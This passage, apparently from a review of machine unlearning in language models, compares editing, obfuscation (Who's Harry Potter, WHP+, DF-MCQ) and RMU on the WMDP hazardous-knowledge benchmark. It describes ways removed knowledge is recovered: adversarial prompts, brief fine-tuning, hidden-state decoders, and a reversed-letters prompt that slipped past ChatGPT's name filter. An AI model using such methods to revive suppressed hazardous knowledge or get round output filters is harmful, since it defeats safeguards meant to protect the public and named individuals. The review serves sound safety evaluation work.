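The reversal is good evidence that the edits left much of the old behaviour recoverable. The mask is too small to store thousands of individual answers, and it worked on facts it had not been trained on. But it was trained to favour old objects over new ones, and some old objects are easy to guess from the relation and the subject's name. Meng and colleagues' figures imply that the unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true object in only about 78% of CounterFact cases. If Holmov and colleagues' sample is similar, 82% is slightly more than there was to restore, so some of the reversals may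 not reflect knowledge. Repeating the editing and masking on a model that had never learned the facts would show how many.

Holmov and colleagues also say that suppression explains why edits don't carry over to related facts, but this argument is weaker. ROME's search uses only the prompt about Marie Curie's discovery and a general description of her, so nothing in it would change the answer to "Who discovered radium?" even if the edit had completely destroyed the original association. The same failure would therefore occur whether the edit suppressed the association or destroyed it.

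Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, found that the old answers can be recovered without changing the edited weights. Across three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, the edited model returned to the original model's top answer for about 80% of facts not used in developing the test. They also applied Holmov and colleagues' mask approach to AlphaEdit, and it recovered between 71% and 78%. AlphaEdit's better protection of other facts therefore doesn't make it better at removing the old one.

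Baser and colleagues warn that recovered behaviour doesn't prove that the knowledge is intact in any particular place. Another of their results supports this caution, because the same intervention raised unedited models' average accuracy on factual questions from 35.8% to 55.1%. Since the intervention can bring out answers that a model doesn't normally give, it is fairer to compare the edited model with the unedited one under the same intervention than with the unedited one without the intervention.

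### Editing towards "I don't know"

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Editing as Unlearning* that an edit used for unlearning can just as well replace the original answer with an admission of ignorance as with a false answer. Like Sun and colleagues, they expect a chat model that never saw the data to admit ignorance. The developer therefore changes "radium" to "I don't know" instead of "krypton". The desired end state is the same as in refusal training, but the developer reaches it with an editing method instead of a refusal loss.

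They compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods in two tests. The first used real-world facts that Llama-2-7B had learned in its original training, and 40 questions were to be forgotten. For the second, they first fine-tuned the model on PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented contracts, and 20 of the questions were to be forgotten. The table shows the word overlap (ROUGE) between the model's answers and the correct ones. Before unlearning, this was .82 for the real-world facts and 1.00 for the contracts. The combined score is one minus the overlap on the forget set, plus the overlap on the retain set, so the maximum is 2. DPO here means preference training towards "I don't know".

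| Method | Original training: forget | Retain | Combined | Fine-tuning: forget | Retain | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | .30 | .62 | 1.32 | .25 | .80 | 1.55 |
| DPO | .36 | .45 | 1.09 | .18 | .86 | 1.68 |
| WISE | .28 | .76 | 1.48 | .68 | .94 | 1.26 |
| AlphaEdit | .08 | .69 | 1.61 | .05 | .25 | 1.20 |

For facts from the original training, both editing methods beat both unlearning methods, even though gradient difference could use the retain set and the editing methods could not. For the fine-tuned contracts, the unlearning methods did better. AlphaEdit wiped out most of the answers it was supposed to keep, and WISE left most of the forget set in place. Li and colleagues say WISE and AlphaEdit also beat DPO on fine-tuned knowledge, but that comparison used a different model, Mistral-7B, on which DPO had destroyed nearly everything.

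Rewording the questions brought some answers back. AlphaEdit's overlap on the forget set of real-world facts rose only from .08 to .14, but WISE's rose from .28 to .46, which suggests that its routing misses some paraphrases. (Zexi Li, the first author, also worked on WISE.)

A model can have a low overlap without politely declining to answer. AlphaEdit sometimes produced strange fragments such as clock times instead of "I don't know". Li and colleagues got better refusals by having the model write a tailored one for each question before the edit. They also merged questions into single edits, which is possible only when the questions can share an answer, such as a refusal. ROME and MEMIT had wrecked the model when applied to the questions one by one. With every five questions merged into one edit and 80 questions to forget, both methods reached combined scores of about 1.6, level with AlphaEdit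 and gradient difference.

These results justify including editing methods as baselines when the goal is to stop a model from giving listed answers while keeping it useful, but they don't show that editing deletes anything. Li and colleagues name retraining without the forget set as the ideal, but they define success only as the model no longer giving the old answer. Their combined score also rewards an overlap of zero, well below that of TOFU's retrained reference model.

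Without a retrained reference, even the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Suppose a model fine-tuned on the other 380 contract questions had an overlap of .30 on the 20 it never saw, because contracts follow patterns. Gradient difference, at .25, would then be closest to the reference on the forget set, and AlphaEdit's .05 would be too low. If the reference scored .05 instead, AlphaEdit would match it exactly on that set, though losing the other answers would still be a flaw. Fine-tuning on 380 questions takes little compute, so this uncertainty was avoidable for the contracts. For facts from the original training, producing such a reference usually takes too much compute, so a developer can claim from these scores only that the model has stopped giving the answers under the wordings tested.

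## Obfuscation with false facts: Harry Potter and the Wikipedia people

Obfuscation with false facts covers a whole subject, such as a series of novels or a person's life, whereas a model edit replaces one fact with one chosen alternative. The developer also cares little which wrong answers the model gives. The best-known example, *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), began as an attempt at deletion. Eldan and Russinovich tried to approximate a Llama-2 model retrained without the Harry Potter novels. Their method needed about one GPU-hour, while training the original model took more than 184,000.

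### Predicting what an ignorant model would write

Eldan and Russinovich asked what a model that had never trained on the Harry Potter novels would predict for each token in them. They rejected gradient ascent because most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If a character says "Hello. My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mainly damages what the model has learned about the phrase "my name is". They instead combined two ways of finding a plausible replacement for each token.

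One way uses a reinforced model, which is a copy of the original trained further on the novels. Tokens that score higher in this copy are probably specific to Harry Potter, so the method penalizes them:

generic score = s − α · max(0, r − s)

Here s is a token's score in the original model, r is its score in the reinforced model, and α is 5. In an invented example, the original model gives "Ron" a score of 8 and "his" a score of 6 after "In the corridor he met", and the reinforced model gives them 9 and 5.5. The generic score for "Ron" is 8 − 5 × 1 = 3, while "his" stays at 6 and now has the higher score. The method fails when the original model already gives "Ron" almost all the probability, because further training then hardly changes the score.

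The other way replaces expressions peculiar to the books with generic ones. GPT-4 picked out about 1,500 names and expressions and suggested substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. Eldan and Russinovich ran the original model on the altered text, recorded its predictions and corrected them with the formula above. They then fine-tuned the model to make these generic predictions from the original text. For example, it should continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would for an unknown Jon, perhaps with "art" rather than "magic". They left repeated names out of the loss because otherwise the model would learn to write that Harry introduced himself as Jon.

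### The claim of erasure and the later tests

Eldan and Russinovich claim to have effectively erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content. They gave the model 300 prompts based on the books and had GPT-4 classify its completions. The resulting "familiarity" score, which gives most weight to details unique to the books, fell from .290 to .007. Scores on seven general benchmarks fell by less than three percentage points. The model now completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". They also found a few leaks, such as Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools, and released the model so that others could look for more.

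The stated aim was deletion, but a score near zero fits concept removal better. A model retrained without the novels would almost certainly still know Harry's friends from reviews and film news. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that their method may also remove what the model learned from Wikipedia, and suggest further training to restore it.

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) tried ten casual prompts on the released model, and two answers named Harry Potter. One explained "muggle" correctly but credited the books to Terry Pratchett. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model readily produced Harry Potter facts when asked in Russian. These answers contradict the claim of erasure, but they don't show that the model retained anything from the novels themselves.

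Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Its familiarity score was 77% lower than the original model's, and it stayed lower in Spanish and Russian. But the treated model answered trivia questions about as well as the original, and did slightly better on those with short answers. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states identified the answers to easy questions equally well in both. Lynch and colleagues point out that the familiarity measure especially favors this method, because a model scores low just by avoiding Harry Potter vocabulary, as the fine-tuning trained it to do. The treated model also became less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology.

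Hu and colleagues applied the same kind of treatment to a model and found that it could name Hermione Granger again after further training on related text that never mentioned her.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, could compare the treated model with a retrained reference, because they started from a model whose training data lacked the novels and then trained it on them. The treated model's score for reciting the books fell from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the reference's 14.3. Its score for answering questions about them fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, while the reference scored 28.9. However, they implemented only the part of the method that uses the reinforced model, which Eldan and Russinovich had already found ineffective without the replacement words. The result is a reason not to judge a method by recitation alone, but it isn't a fair test of the full method.

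### Borrowing another person's life

Liu and colleagues adapted the replacement idea to 100 little-known people with Wikipedia pages, in a version called WHP+, after *Who's Harry Potter*. To obscure the model's information about Wilhelm Wattenbach, they change "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" to "Paul Marston was born in", prompt the model to use its information about Marston, and record its predictions. They then change any "Paul Marston" in those predictions back to "Wilhelm Wattenbach" and train the model to give the edited predictions for the original sentence. This training attaches another person's life story, often a made-up one, to Wattenbach's name.

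Changing the name back keeps the model's answers on the original subject. When Liu and colleagues skipped this step and used famous people as substitutes, a model that was asked for Dany Robin's birth name gave Donald Trump's.

Their full method averages the predictions for 20 substitutes:

P(next token) = (1/20) · [P₁(next token) + … + P₂₀(next token)]

If each substitute suggests a different birthplace, averaging spreads the probability thinly across many places. Replies such as "I don't know" then start to appear, even though nobody trained the model on refusals. With the 20-name model, over 90% of the answers to questions about its targets were that the information was unavailable.

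Liu and colleagues also tested both versions on TOFU's invented authors, for which a retrained reference model exists. The version with a single substitute came closer to the reference model, which gave some possible answers much higher probability than others. Averaging over several substitutes made the answers about equally probable. Using more substitutes therefore improved behaviour by Liu and colleagues' criteria, which include not making up facts, but approximated deletion less well.

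### Entropy and three kinds of question

Sun and colleagues argue that methods like WHP+ add confusing facts and leave the true one in place. They propose to detect this by measuring uncertainty with entropy, H = −Σ p · log p, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally probable. Their criterion for unlearning is

H(Y | X, R; D) ≈ H(Y | X, R; D∖F)

where X is the person, R is a relation such as "born in", and Y ranges over the possible answers. The left side is the treated model's uncertainty, and the right side is that of a model trained without the fact F. They expect obfuscation to leave entropy too low, because it moves probability from the true answer to a limited number of false ones.

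Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, but not which answers receive it. In the invented example of Wattenbach's birthplace, the retrained reference gave Berlin .35 and Rantzau .25. Swapping these two numbers makes Rantzau, the true answer, the most likely one and leaves the entropy unchanged. A model can therefore meet the criterion without behaving like the reference.

Sun and colleagues test each fact with three kinds of question. An open question asks where Wattenbach was born. A yes-no question asks whether he was born in a particular place, which may be the true one, Rantzau, or a false one such as Geneva. A multiple-choice question offers the true answer, a false answer from the obfuscation training and three other false answers. Varying the format is sensible, since *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that unlearning methods struggle even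 against simple questions when their format varies.

### Flattening the choices

Sun and colleagues' own method, DF-MCQ (distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions), trains a model to find every option equally likely. The original model writes 20 passages about the target, and a language model turns them into 300 to 400 questions. Nobody has to mark the right answers. The loss is

L = Σ KL(P(c|q) ‖ U) + Σ KL(P(c|q′) ‖ P₀(c|q′))

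where q is a question about the target, c is an option, and U gives every option the same probability. The second sum covers questions q′ about other people and keeps the answers close to those of the original model, P₀.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with five pairs of people from Liu and colleagues' dataset, treating one pair at a time. Overlap in the table is the ROUGE score on a scale of 0 to 100. Guessing among five options would give 20% accuracy, and the highest possible entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61.

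| Model | Overlap, open questions | Refuses open questions | Correct in multiple choice | Entropy in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.04 | 0% | 74.26% | .18 |
| WHP+ | 21.01 | 9.23% | 36.73% | 1.10 |
| DF-MCQ | 10.70 | 92.72% | 18.86% | 1.61 |

WHP+ looks fairly effective on open questions, but on multiple-choice questions the model still picks the true answer much more often than chance. Accuracy varies widely between people. For one pair, accuracy after WHP+ was 71.79%, higher than the original model's 48.72%. Across the other four pairs, it fell from about 81% to 28%, and for two of them it was close to chance. A developer who promises privacy to individuals should therefore report results for each person, because an average can hide those whose facts still leak.

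The gap in refusals is less informative. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4 classified 82% of WHP+'s answers as saying the information was unavailable, compared with 9.23% here. Sun and colleagues used a newer base model and trained WHP+ on generated passages, whereas Liu and colleagues' standard version trains on the Wikipedia pages. The low figure may reflect this implementation more than the method.

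### Answering "yes" to everything

On yes-no questions, the WHP+ model answered "yes" every time the target's name appeared. The table converts Sun and colleagues' accuracy figures into the share of "yes" answers. They told the DF-MCQ model it had to answer yes or no, because it otherwise tended to refuse.

| Model | "Yes" to true statements | "Yes" to false statements from WHP+'s training | "Yes" to other false statements |
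|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 30% | 48% |
| WHP+ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DF-MCQ | 78% | 58% | 66% |

More obfuscation passages and higher learning rates both made the model answer "yes" more often. Across these settings, the share of "yes" answers had a correlation of .84 with success at hiding the facts on open questions. The model may learn to agree because the passages assert things about the target and presumably seldom deny any.

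WHP+'s perfect accuracy on true statements does not show that it retains knowledge, because it labels as true both the correct statement that Wattenbach was born in Rantzau and the false statement that he was born in Geneva. Sun and colleagues treat this accuracy as a failure to remove knowledge, but the multiple-choice results are much better evidence that WHP+ leaves knowledge behind.

The same caution applies to DF-MCQ. Its accuracy on true statements stayed at 77.60%, but it also said "yes" to most false statements. The difference of 12 to 20 points between the two "yes" rates could reflect leftover knowledge or just hints in the names, and there were only 23 true statements. When Sun and colleagues used a different set of false answers, taken partly from DF-MCQ's own training questions, the model said "yes" to about 69% to 75% of them, which nearly closes the gap. So the yes-no test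 doesn't show whether DF-MCQ removed the facts.

### Does DF-MCQ remove knowledge?

Sun and colleagues say that it does. Their strongest evidence is the near-random multiple-choice performance, but the entropy score measures almost exactly what the training maximized. For five options,

KL(P ‖ U) = ln 5 − H(P)

so lowering the first part of the loss is the same as raising the entropy. A score of 1.61 shows that the training worked and carried over to new questions about the same people. It can't show whether the model lost the facts or learned to give flat answers whenever it sees certain names.

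The refusals are more interesting because the loss contains none. Sun and colleagues argue that removing the knowledge is the easiest way for a model to become equally unsure of every option. However, they also adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the target, which partly explains the high refusal rate. The model may have learned to treat the name as unfamiliar, which would trigger the refusals it already gives for unknown people. A recovery test like Singh and colleagues' might have distinguished this from real removal, but Sun and colleagues didn't run one. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods create an illusion of forgetting while information still leaks from the models' hidden states. Sun and colleagues didn't check for such leaks either.

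They also built no retrained reference, although their criterion compares the treated model with a model trained without the fact. They used maximum entropy and refusal instead, and neither is a safe substitute. A model trained without any text about Wilhelm Wattenbach could still guess from his name that he was German, and should give a German birthplace a higher probability than New York. Liu and colleagues' reference on TOFU also strongly favored some answers over others. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), a reference model asked about the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa repeated itself meaninglessly instead of refusing or guessing. This is only one answer, but it shows that a model trained without a fact doesn't always refuse when asked about it.

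*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppressing what a model says, weakening its internal representation of the knowledge, and true forgetting, which corresponds to deletion. DF-MCQ's results establish suppression more convincingly than WHP+'s do. Testing DF-MCQ on TOFU, where retraining takes little compute, would have been a natural next step.

Sun and colleagues write that there is "no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning". They suggest that with unlimited false facts, dropping the true one would be easier for a model than memorizing all the alternatives. Liu and colleagues found that refusals rose with more substitutes, which fits this idea but would fit equally well if the model kept the fact and stopped using it.

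### What false answers cost the user

In Sun and colleagues' tests, the WHP+ model produced the false answer that Wattenbach had been Chancellor of Germany. In Liu and colleagues' tests, their version of the Harry Potter method led the model to describe the humanist and poet Benedetto Varchi as a Swiss-Italian mathematician and give dates of birth and death. A user cannot know that these answers come from deliberate obfuscation, and the precise details make them more believable. If the target is a living person, the developer protects that person's privacy by spreading false statements about them.

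The false facts can also spread to subjects that the unlearning did not target. After WHP+, the model placed the village of Rantzau in New York State. After DF-MCQ, it still placed the village in Germany, and its answers to open questions about neighbouring subjects were preserved. However, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those subjects fell from 76.73% to 63.19%, compared with 73.08% after WHP+.

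*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a dilemma identified by Tan and colleagues. Aggressive unlearning makes a model less useful, but after cautious unlearning the model fluently fills the gap with new fabrications. Their remedy is to train the model to fall back on a response such as "I'm not sure", in line with the honesty that Gu and colleagues call for.

If the aim is only non-disclosure, a developer should compare obfuscation with instructing the model to act as if it had never heard of the person. Liu and colleagues found that this instruction protected the targets well in ordinary use, but it also made the model refuse unrelated questions and mostly failed under adversarial prompts. WHP+ did better on both counts. Whether that justifies the false biographies depends on how often users would believe them, which neither group measured.

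## Obfuscation of internal states: hazardous biology and cyber knowledge

Obfuscation of internal states disrupts the numbers that a model computes while reading text about a particular subject. The developer doesn't have to write false facts, which would be difficult to do for a whole field of science. The best-known method of this kind, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), appeared with WMDP, one of the most widely used benchmarks for unlearning.

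### What WMDP measures

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public list of questions about building weapons would itself be dangerous, so the experts who wrote them asked about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms a component of dangerous knowledge.

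The goal is to lower a model's accuracy on the WMDP questions while keeping its general ability, which Li and colleagues measured mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

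To check the proxy, they used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, the open model from the refusal experiments, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is reasonable evidence that the effect extends beyond the public questions, though it comes from one small model.

### How RMU works

The developer picks one fairly early layer and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout training. The vector has no meaning. The model then trains on two kinds of text: documents about the hazardous subject, and ordinary Wikipedia articles. The loss is

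L = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over ordinary tokens of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

M(t) is the hidden state for token t at the chosen layer, and M₀(t) is the same state in a frozen copy of the original model. The constant c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with u = (.6, .8) and c = 10. The target for every hazardous token is then (6, 8). A token with the state (1, −2) contributes 5² + 10² = 125 to the loss. Once training has moved its state to (5, 7), it contributes 2. The target for an ordinary token is its original state. If training moves the token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the squared distance is .01, which is multiplied by α and so adds 1 to the loss when α is 100.

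The first term therefore pushes the states for all hazardous text towards the same long vector, whatever they encoded before. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers struggle to process such long vectors. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. (ReVa's loss has the same first term, with its refusal vector in place of u.)

Li and colleagues also collected harmless biology and computing texts for the second term, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text. Texts close to the hazardous subject risked reteaching the model what the first term was disrupting. As a result, the training doesn't specifically protect knowledge of harmless virology.

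### Accuracy in 2024 and 2026

The table shows the original results. Guessing would give 25% in every column.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% |

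RMU did far better than the earlier methods in the comparison. Selective synaptic dampening, which had removed one kind of poison from image classifiers, left Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy at 50.2% and lowered its MMLU score to 40.7%.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested RMU and four other methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They added two measurements to the usual ones: the highest accuracy that any of several adversarial prompts produced on the hazardous questions, and accuracy on 100 harmless questions from the same specialist areas. The table gives their biology results for three of the methods. ELM (erasure of language memory) suppresses words that the model itself associates with an expert on the subject.

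| Model | Hazardous biology | With the strongest prompt | MMLU | Harmless specialist questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| after RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| after ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| after NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| after RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
| after ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 28% |
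| after NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 42.3% | 26% |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU's figures nearly match those from 2024. NPO and ELM look better in the first column, but adversarial prompts roughly doubled their accuracy while raising RMU's by less than five points.

The Llama-3-8B results are harder to interpret. Diamant and colleagues credit RMU with robust erasure in biology on this model, but the model also lost more than half of its margin over guessing on MMLU. The RMU version for cybersecurity scored 23.0% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Much of this robustness may be due to general damage, since a model that can't answer ordinary questions will also resist adversarial prompts.

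Newer methods continue to improve on the original two scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B.

### Why 25% is a policy target

Li and colleagues collected the hazardous documents used in RMU from the research database PubMed and the code-sharing site GitHub to represent the subject. These documents aren't a forget set in the sense that deletion requires. Nobody has a list of the training texts from which Zephyr-7B learned virology, and a model retrained without the collected documents would presumably still learn much of the same material from textbooks and other papers.

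The goal is therefore concept removal. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) classify WMDP this way in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, and regard TOFU, which uses invented authors, as closer to deletion. The matching comparison for WMDP would be a concept-free reference model, trained on data with all hazardous biology filtered out. None of these experiments includes one.

Such a model might well score above 25%, because it could use ordinary biology to rule out some options and might pick up clues from the wording. Suppose it scored 38%. A treated model that scored 31% would then have lost more than the concept, and one that scored 25% would have lost even more. A developer might still prefer 25%, since a correct answer could help an attacker whether the model remembered it or worked it out, but the developer would have to justify that choice as a decision about acceptable risk.

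A score near 25% doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. In several of Diamant and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B scored exactly 24.67% both after RMU and after a variant of NPO. Most likely, both versions answered every question with the same letter, which would score about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

### Recovery after further training

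Li and colleagues, who developed RMU, wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a review by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that unlearning techniques obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it. Relying on a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues, it reports that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights.

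How much this matters depends on who controls the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that run a model on their own servers. Such a company can apply RMU after any extra training a customer requests, so customers never train the treated model. Once anyone can download the weights, the company loses this protection. Li and colleagues say their work doesn't address relearning in open models.

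Ataee and Triantafillou also gave treated copies of Llama-3.1-8B a modest amount of further training. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions. Three versions that unlearning had barely changed gained less than one point from the same training, which suggests that the training added little knowledge the original model lacked. But a model with no knowledge of the subject might have learned more from it. Only a concept-free reference would show how much of the 27 points was new learning.

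### How scattered a subject's internal states are

Since test scores can't distinguish ignorance from suppression, some researchers examine hidden states. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of questions that differ only in a name, such as one about Harry Potter and one about an anonymous substitute. Subtracting the model's hidden state for the second question from its hidden state for the first cancels much of what the questions share, such as their grammar, and leaves what the name contributes.

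Peleg and colleagues expect a familiar name to shift the hidden state in a similar direction whatever the question is, and an unfamiliar name to shift it in unrelated directions. To measure this, they sort the differences from about 100 questions into groups, average each group and scale each average to length 1. One of their scores for scatter is

S = average of ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖² = 2 − 2 · (average cosine between dᵢ and dⱼ)

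where dᵢ and dⱼ are the directions for two different groups. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If the average cosine is .8, S is .4, and if all the directions are at right angles, S is 2.

Ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families were tested on 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU's invented authors. None of the models could answer any of the TOFU questions. In all ten models, S was higher for the invented authors than for Harry Potter, by an average of 1.2.

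The gap is very large, but the choice of layer inflates it and the choice of questions may too. For each model, Peleg and colleagues used the layer with the greatest separation, though a fixed layer about 80% of the way through the model also gave the expected result. The two sets of questions also differ in more than familiarity. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so 100 questions must cover at least five authors, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. Several unrelated names could produce more scatter than one set of related names even if the model knew them all. Fine-tuning the models on TOFU and measuring S again would be a good control, because it would change what the models know while keeping the names the same.

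Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models, targeting knowledge of Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent reduced the overlap with the correct answers to zero but left S almost unchanged, as one would expect if it had only suppressed the answers. RMU, which acts on hidden states directly, changed the scatter more noticeably.

The relationship between scatter and the amount of knowledge recovered depended on the recovery test. When the test added examples to the prompt, higher S correlated with less recovery (−.51). In two other tests, one using adversarial text and one interfering with internal activity, the best predictors were related scores based on entropy, and more scatter correlated with more recovery (.45 and .48). No score reliably predicted the results of a fourth test, based on membership inference.

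Peleg and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a prompt can revive knowledge only along one coherent direction, whereas the other two tests may work better when there are many directions to exploit. The prompt examples also recovered almost nothing under any method, so the −.51 describes differences between very small amounts. A developer who found highly scattered states after unlearning couldn't yet tell whether this made the knowledge harder or easier to recover.

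### Decoding answers from hidden layers

Li and colleagues had already looked for remaining knowledge inside RMU models in 2024. They trained linear classifiers to pick the right option from the hidden states at each layer. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than superficially hide knowledge.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses a more demanding test. The researchers trained a small decoder for each layer on 80% of the questions to write full answers from the hidden states, then tested it on the other 20%. RMU had looked better than NPO on the multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology because its accuracy was lower (31.2% against 42.5%), but it leaked substantially more when tested with the decoders. Picking one of four letters requires much less information from the hidden state than writing an answer, so a model can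 fail the multiple-choice test and still hold information that a decoder can turn into text.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason why a model's outputs can conceal what its hidden states contain. The last step of a language model computes a score for every token from the final hidden state R:

scores = W·R + b

Suppose that moving R in some direction v adds the same amount to every score. Scores of 2 and 1 might then become 5 and 4, which give the same probabilities. Information stored along v has no effect on the output but is still present in R. The theorem shows that the hidden states can contain any amount of information even when the output reveals none of it. It doesn't show that unlearning produces this situation in practice, which is why the decoders are needed.

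In one example from a benchmark of news articles, the question was in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but a decoder attached to a layer near the end gave the right year, 2005. A decoder could sometimes get a year right by chance, or by learning the usual form of the answers from its training questions. Training the same decoders on a retrained reference would show how often this happens, and on TOFU that would take little compute.

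The paper proposes PARS, which trains the model to make such decoders fail. The test on the news benchmark involved training each treated model further on a small part of the forget set, then measuring how closely it reproduced the original articles. PARS scored 26.8, compared with 39.5 for the next best method and 56.3 for the original model before unlearning. The paper reports a 61% improvement over an earlier method, SAM, but its scores of 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM imply about 35%. The paper tests PARS only on the news articles and TOFU, so its effect on hazardous knowledge is unknown.

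### Harm to harmless questions nearby

RMU's main drawback is for people who need knowledge close to the hazardous subject. Li and colleagues found that it preserved accuracy on college biology and college computer science but greatly lowered it on introductory virology and computer security. They didn't apply RMU to chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage.

This problem is hard to see in the overall MMLU score because few MMLU questions are about virology or security. In Diamant and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by one point on MMLU overall and by three points on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. On the harmless specialist questions, accuracy fell from 98% to 47%.

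GPT-5.2, a language model, wrote those specialist questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones. The questions also seem easier than the intended PhD level, since the original models answered nearly all of them correctly but only about two thirds of the hazardous ones. Even so, a fall of 51 points on 100 questions is far too large to be due to chance.

ELM evidently suppressed much of Zephyr-7B's harmless biology knowledge without removing it. After ELM, the model answered only 28% of the harmless biology questions, but it answered 93% when the prompt included some harmless context. With the same kind of context, the RMU version fell from 47% to 25%.

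TRIAGE, Ataee and Triantafillou's evaluation, looks for harm of this kind inside the model. It uses three sets of text: the subject to remove, neighbouring material to keep and general text. For each set C, it measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight θᵢ:

Fᵢ(C) = average over the texts in C of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

The shift for a set is the size of the change in F after unlearning, as a percentage of the size of the original F. Ideally, unlearning would cause a large shift for the subject and almost none for the other two sets.

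On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU produced a shift of 7.05% for the hazardous subject, 6.04% for the neighbouring material and 0.24% for general text. Of the 12 methods, only RMU clearly changed the model and affected the hazardous subject more than the neighbouring material. Ataee and Triantafillou call this difference real but modest. It may not be real, because it is only about one point and the neighbouring figure alone has a margin of error of 1.19 points. On Zephyr-7B, RMU changed the neighbouring material at least as much as the hazardous subject, and on Qwen3-32B it barely changed anything. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that spares neighbouring knowledge in one model will do so in another.

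Measuring these internal shifts can't replace testing a model with ordinary questions. Preference training caused a 17.82% shift on neighbouring material but lowered accuracy on neighbouring questions by only 6.6% of its original value. Across the 12 methods, the internal and behavioural measures of selectivity were essentially uncorrelated (−.13). Ataee and Triantafillou recommend treating a large shift on neighbouring material as a reason to test a model further.

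A developer who claims to have removed a hazardous ability and kept the rest should therefore report the same treated model's accuracy on questions about hazardous, neighbouring and general knowledge, with the original model and RMU as baselines. If the weights will be public, the developer should also test whether the hazardous ability can be recovered. Li and colleagues don't expect to avoid all harm to neighbouring knowledge. They suggest giving the treated model to the general public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, which requires the developer to verify its customers' identities and intentions.

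## Output filters and what the law asks for

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to the AI Incident Database, it broke off partway through its reply, removed the text it had already written and showed an error message. A few other names had the same effect, including those of the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer ChatGPT Breaks When Asked About Two Law Professors* reports that typing one of these names anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. So did giving ChatGPT the letters of "David Mayer" in reverse order and asking it to read the name. That prompt didn't contain the name itself, so the check probably covered outputs as well as inputs.

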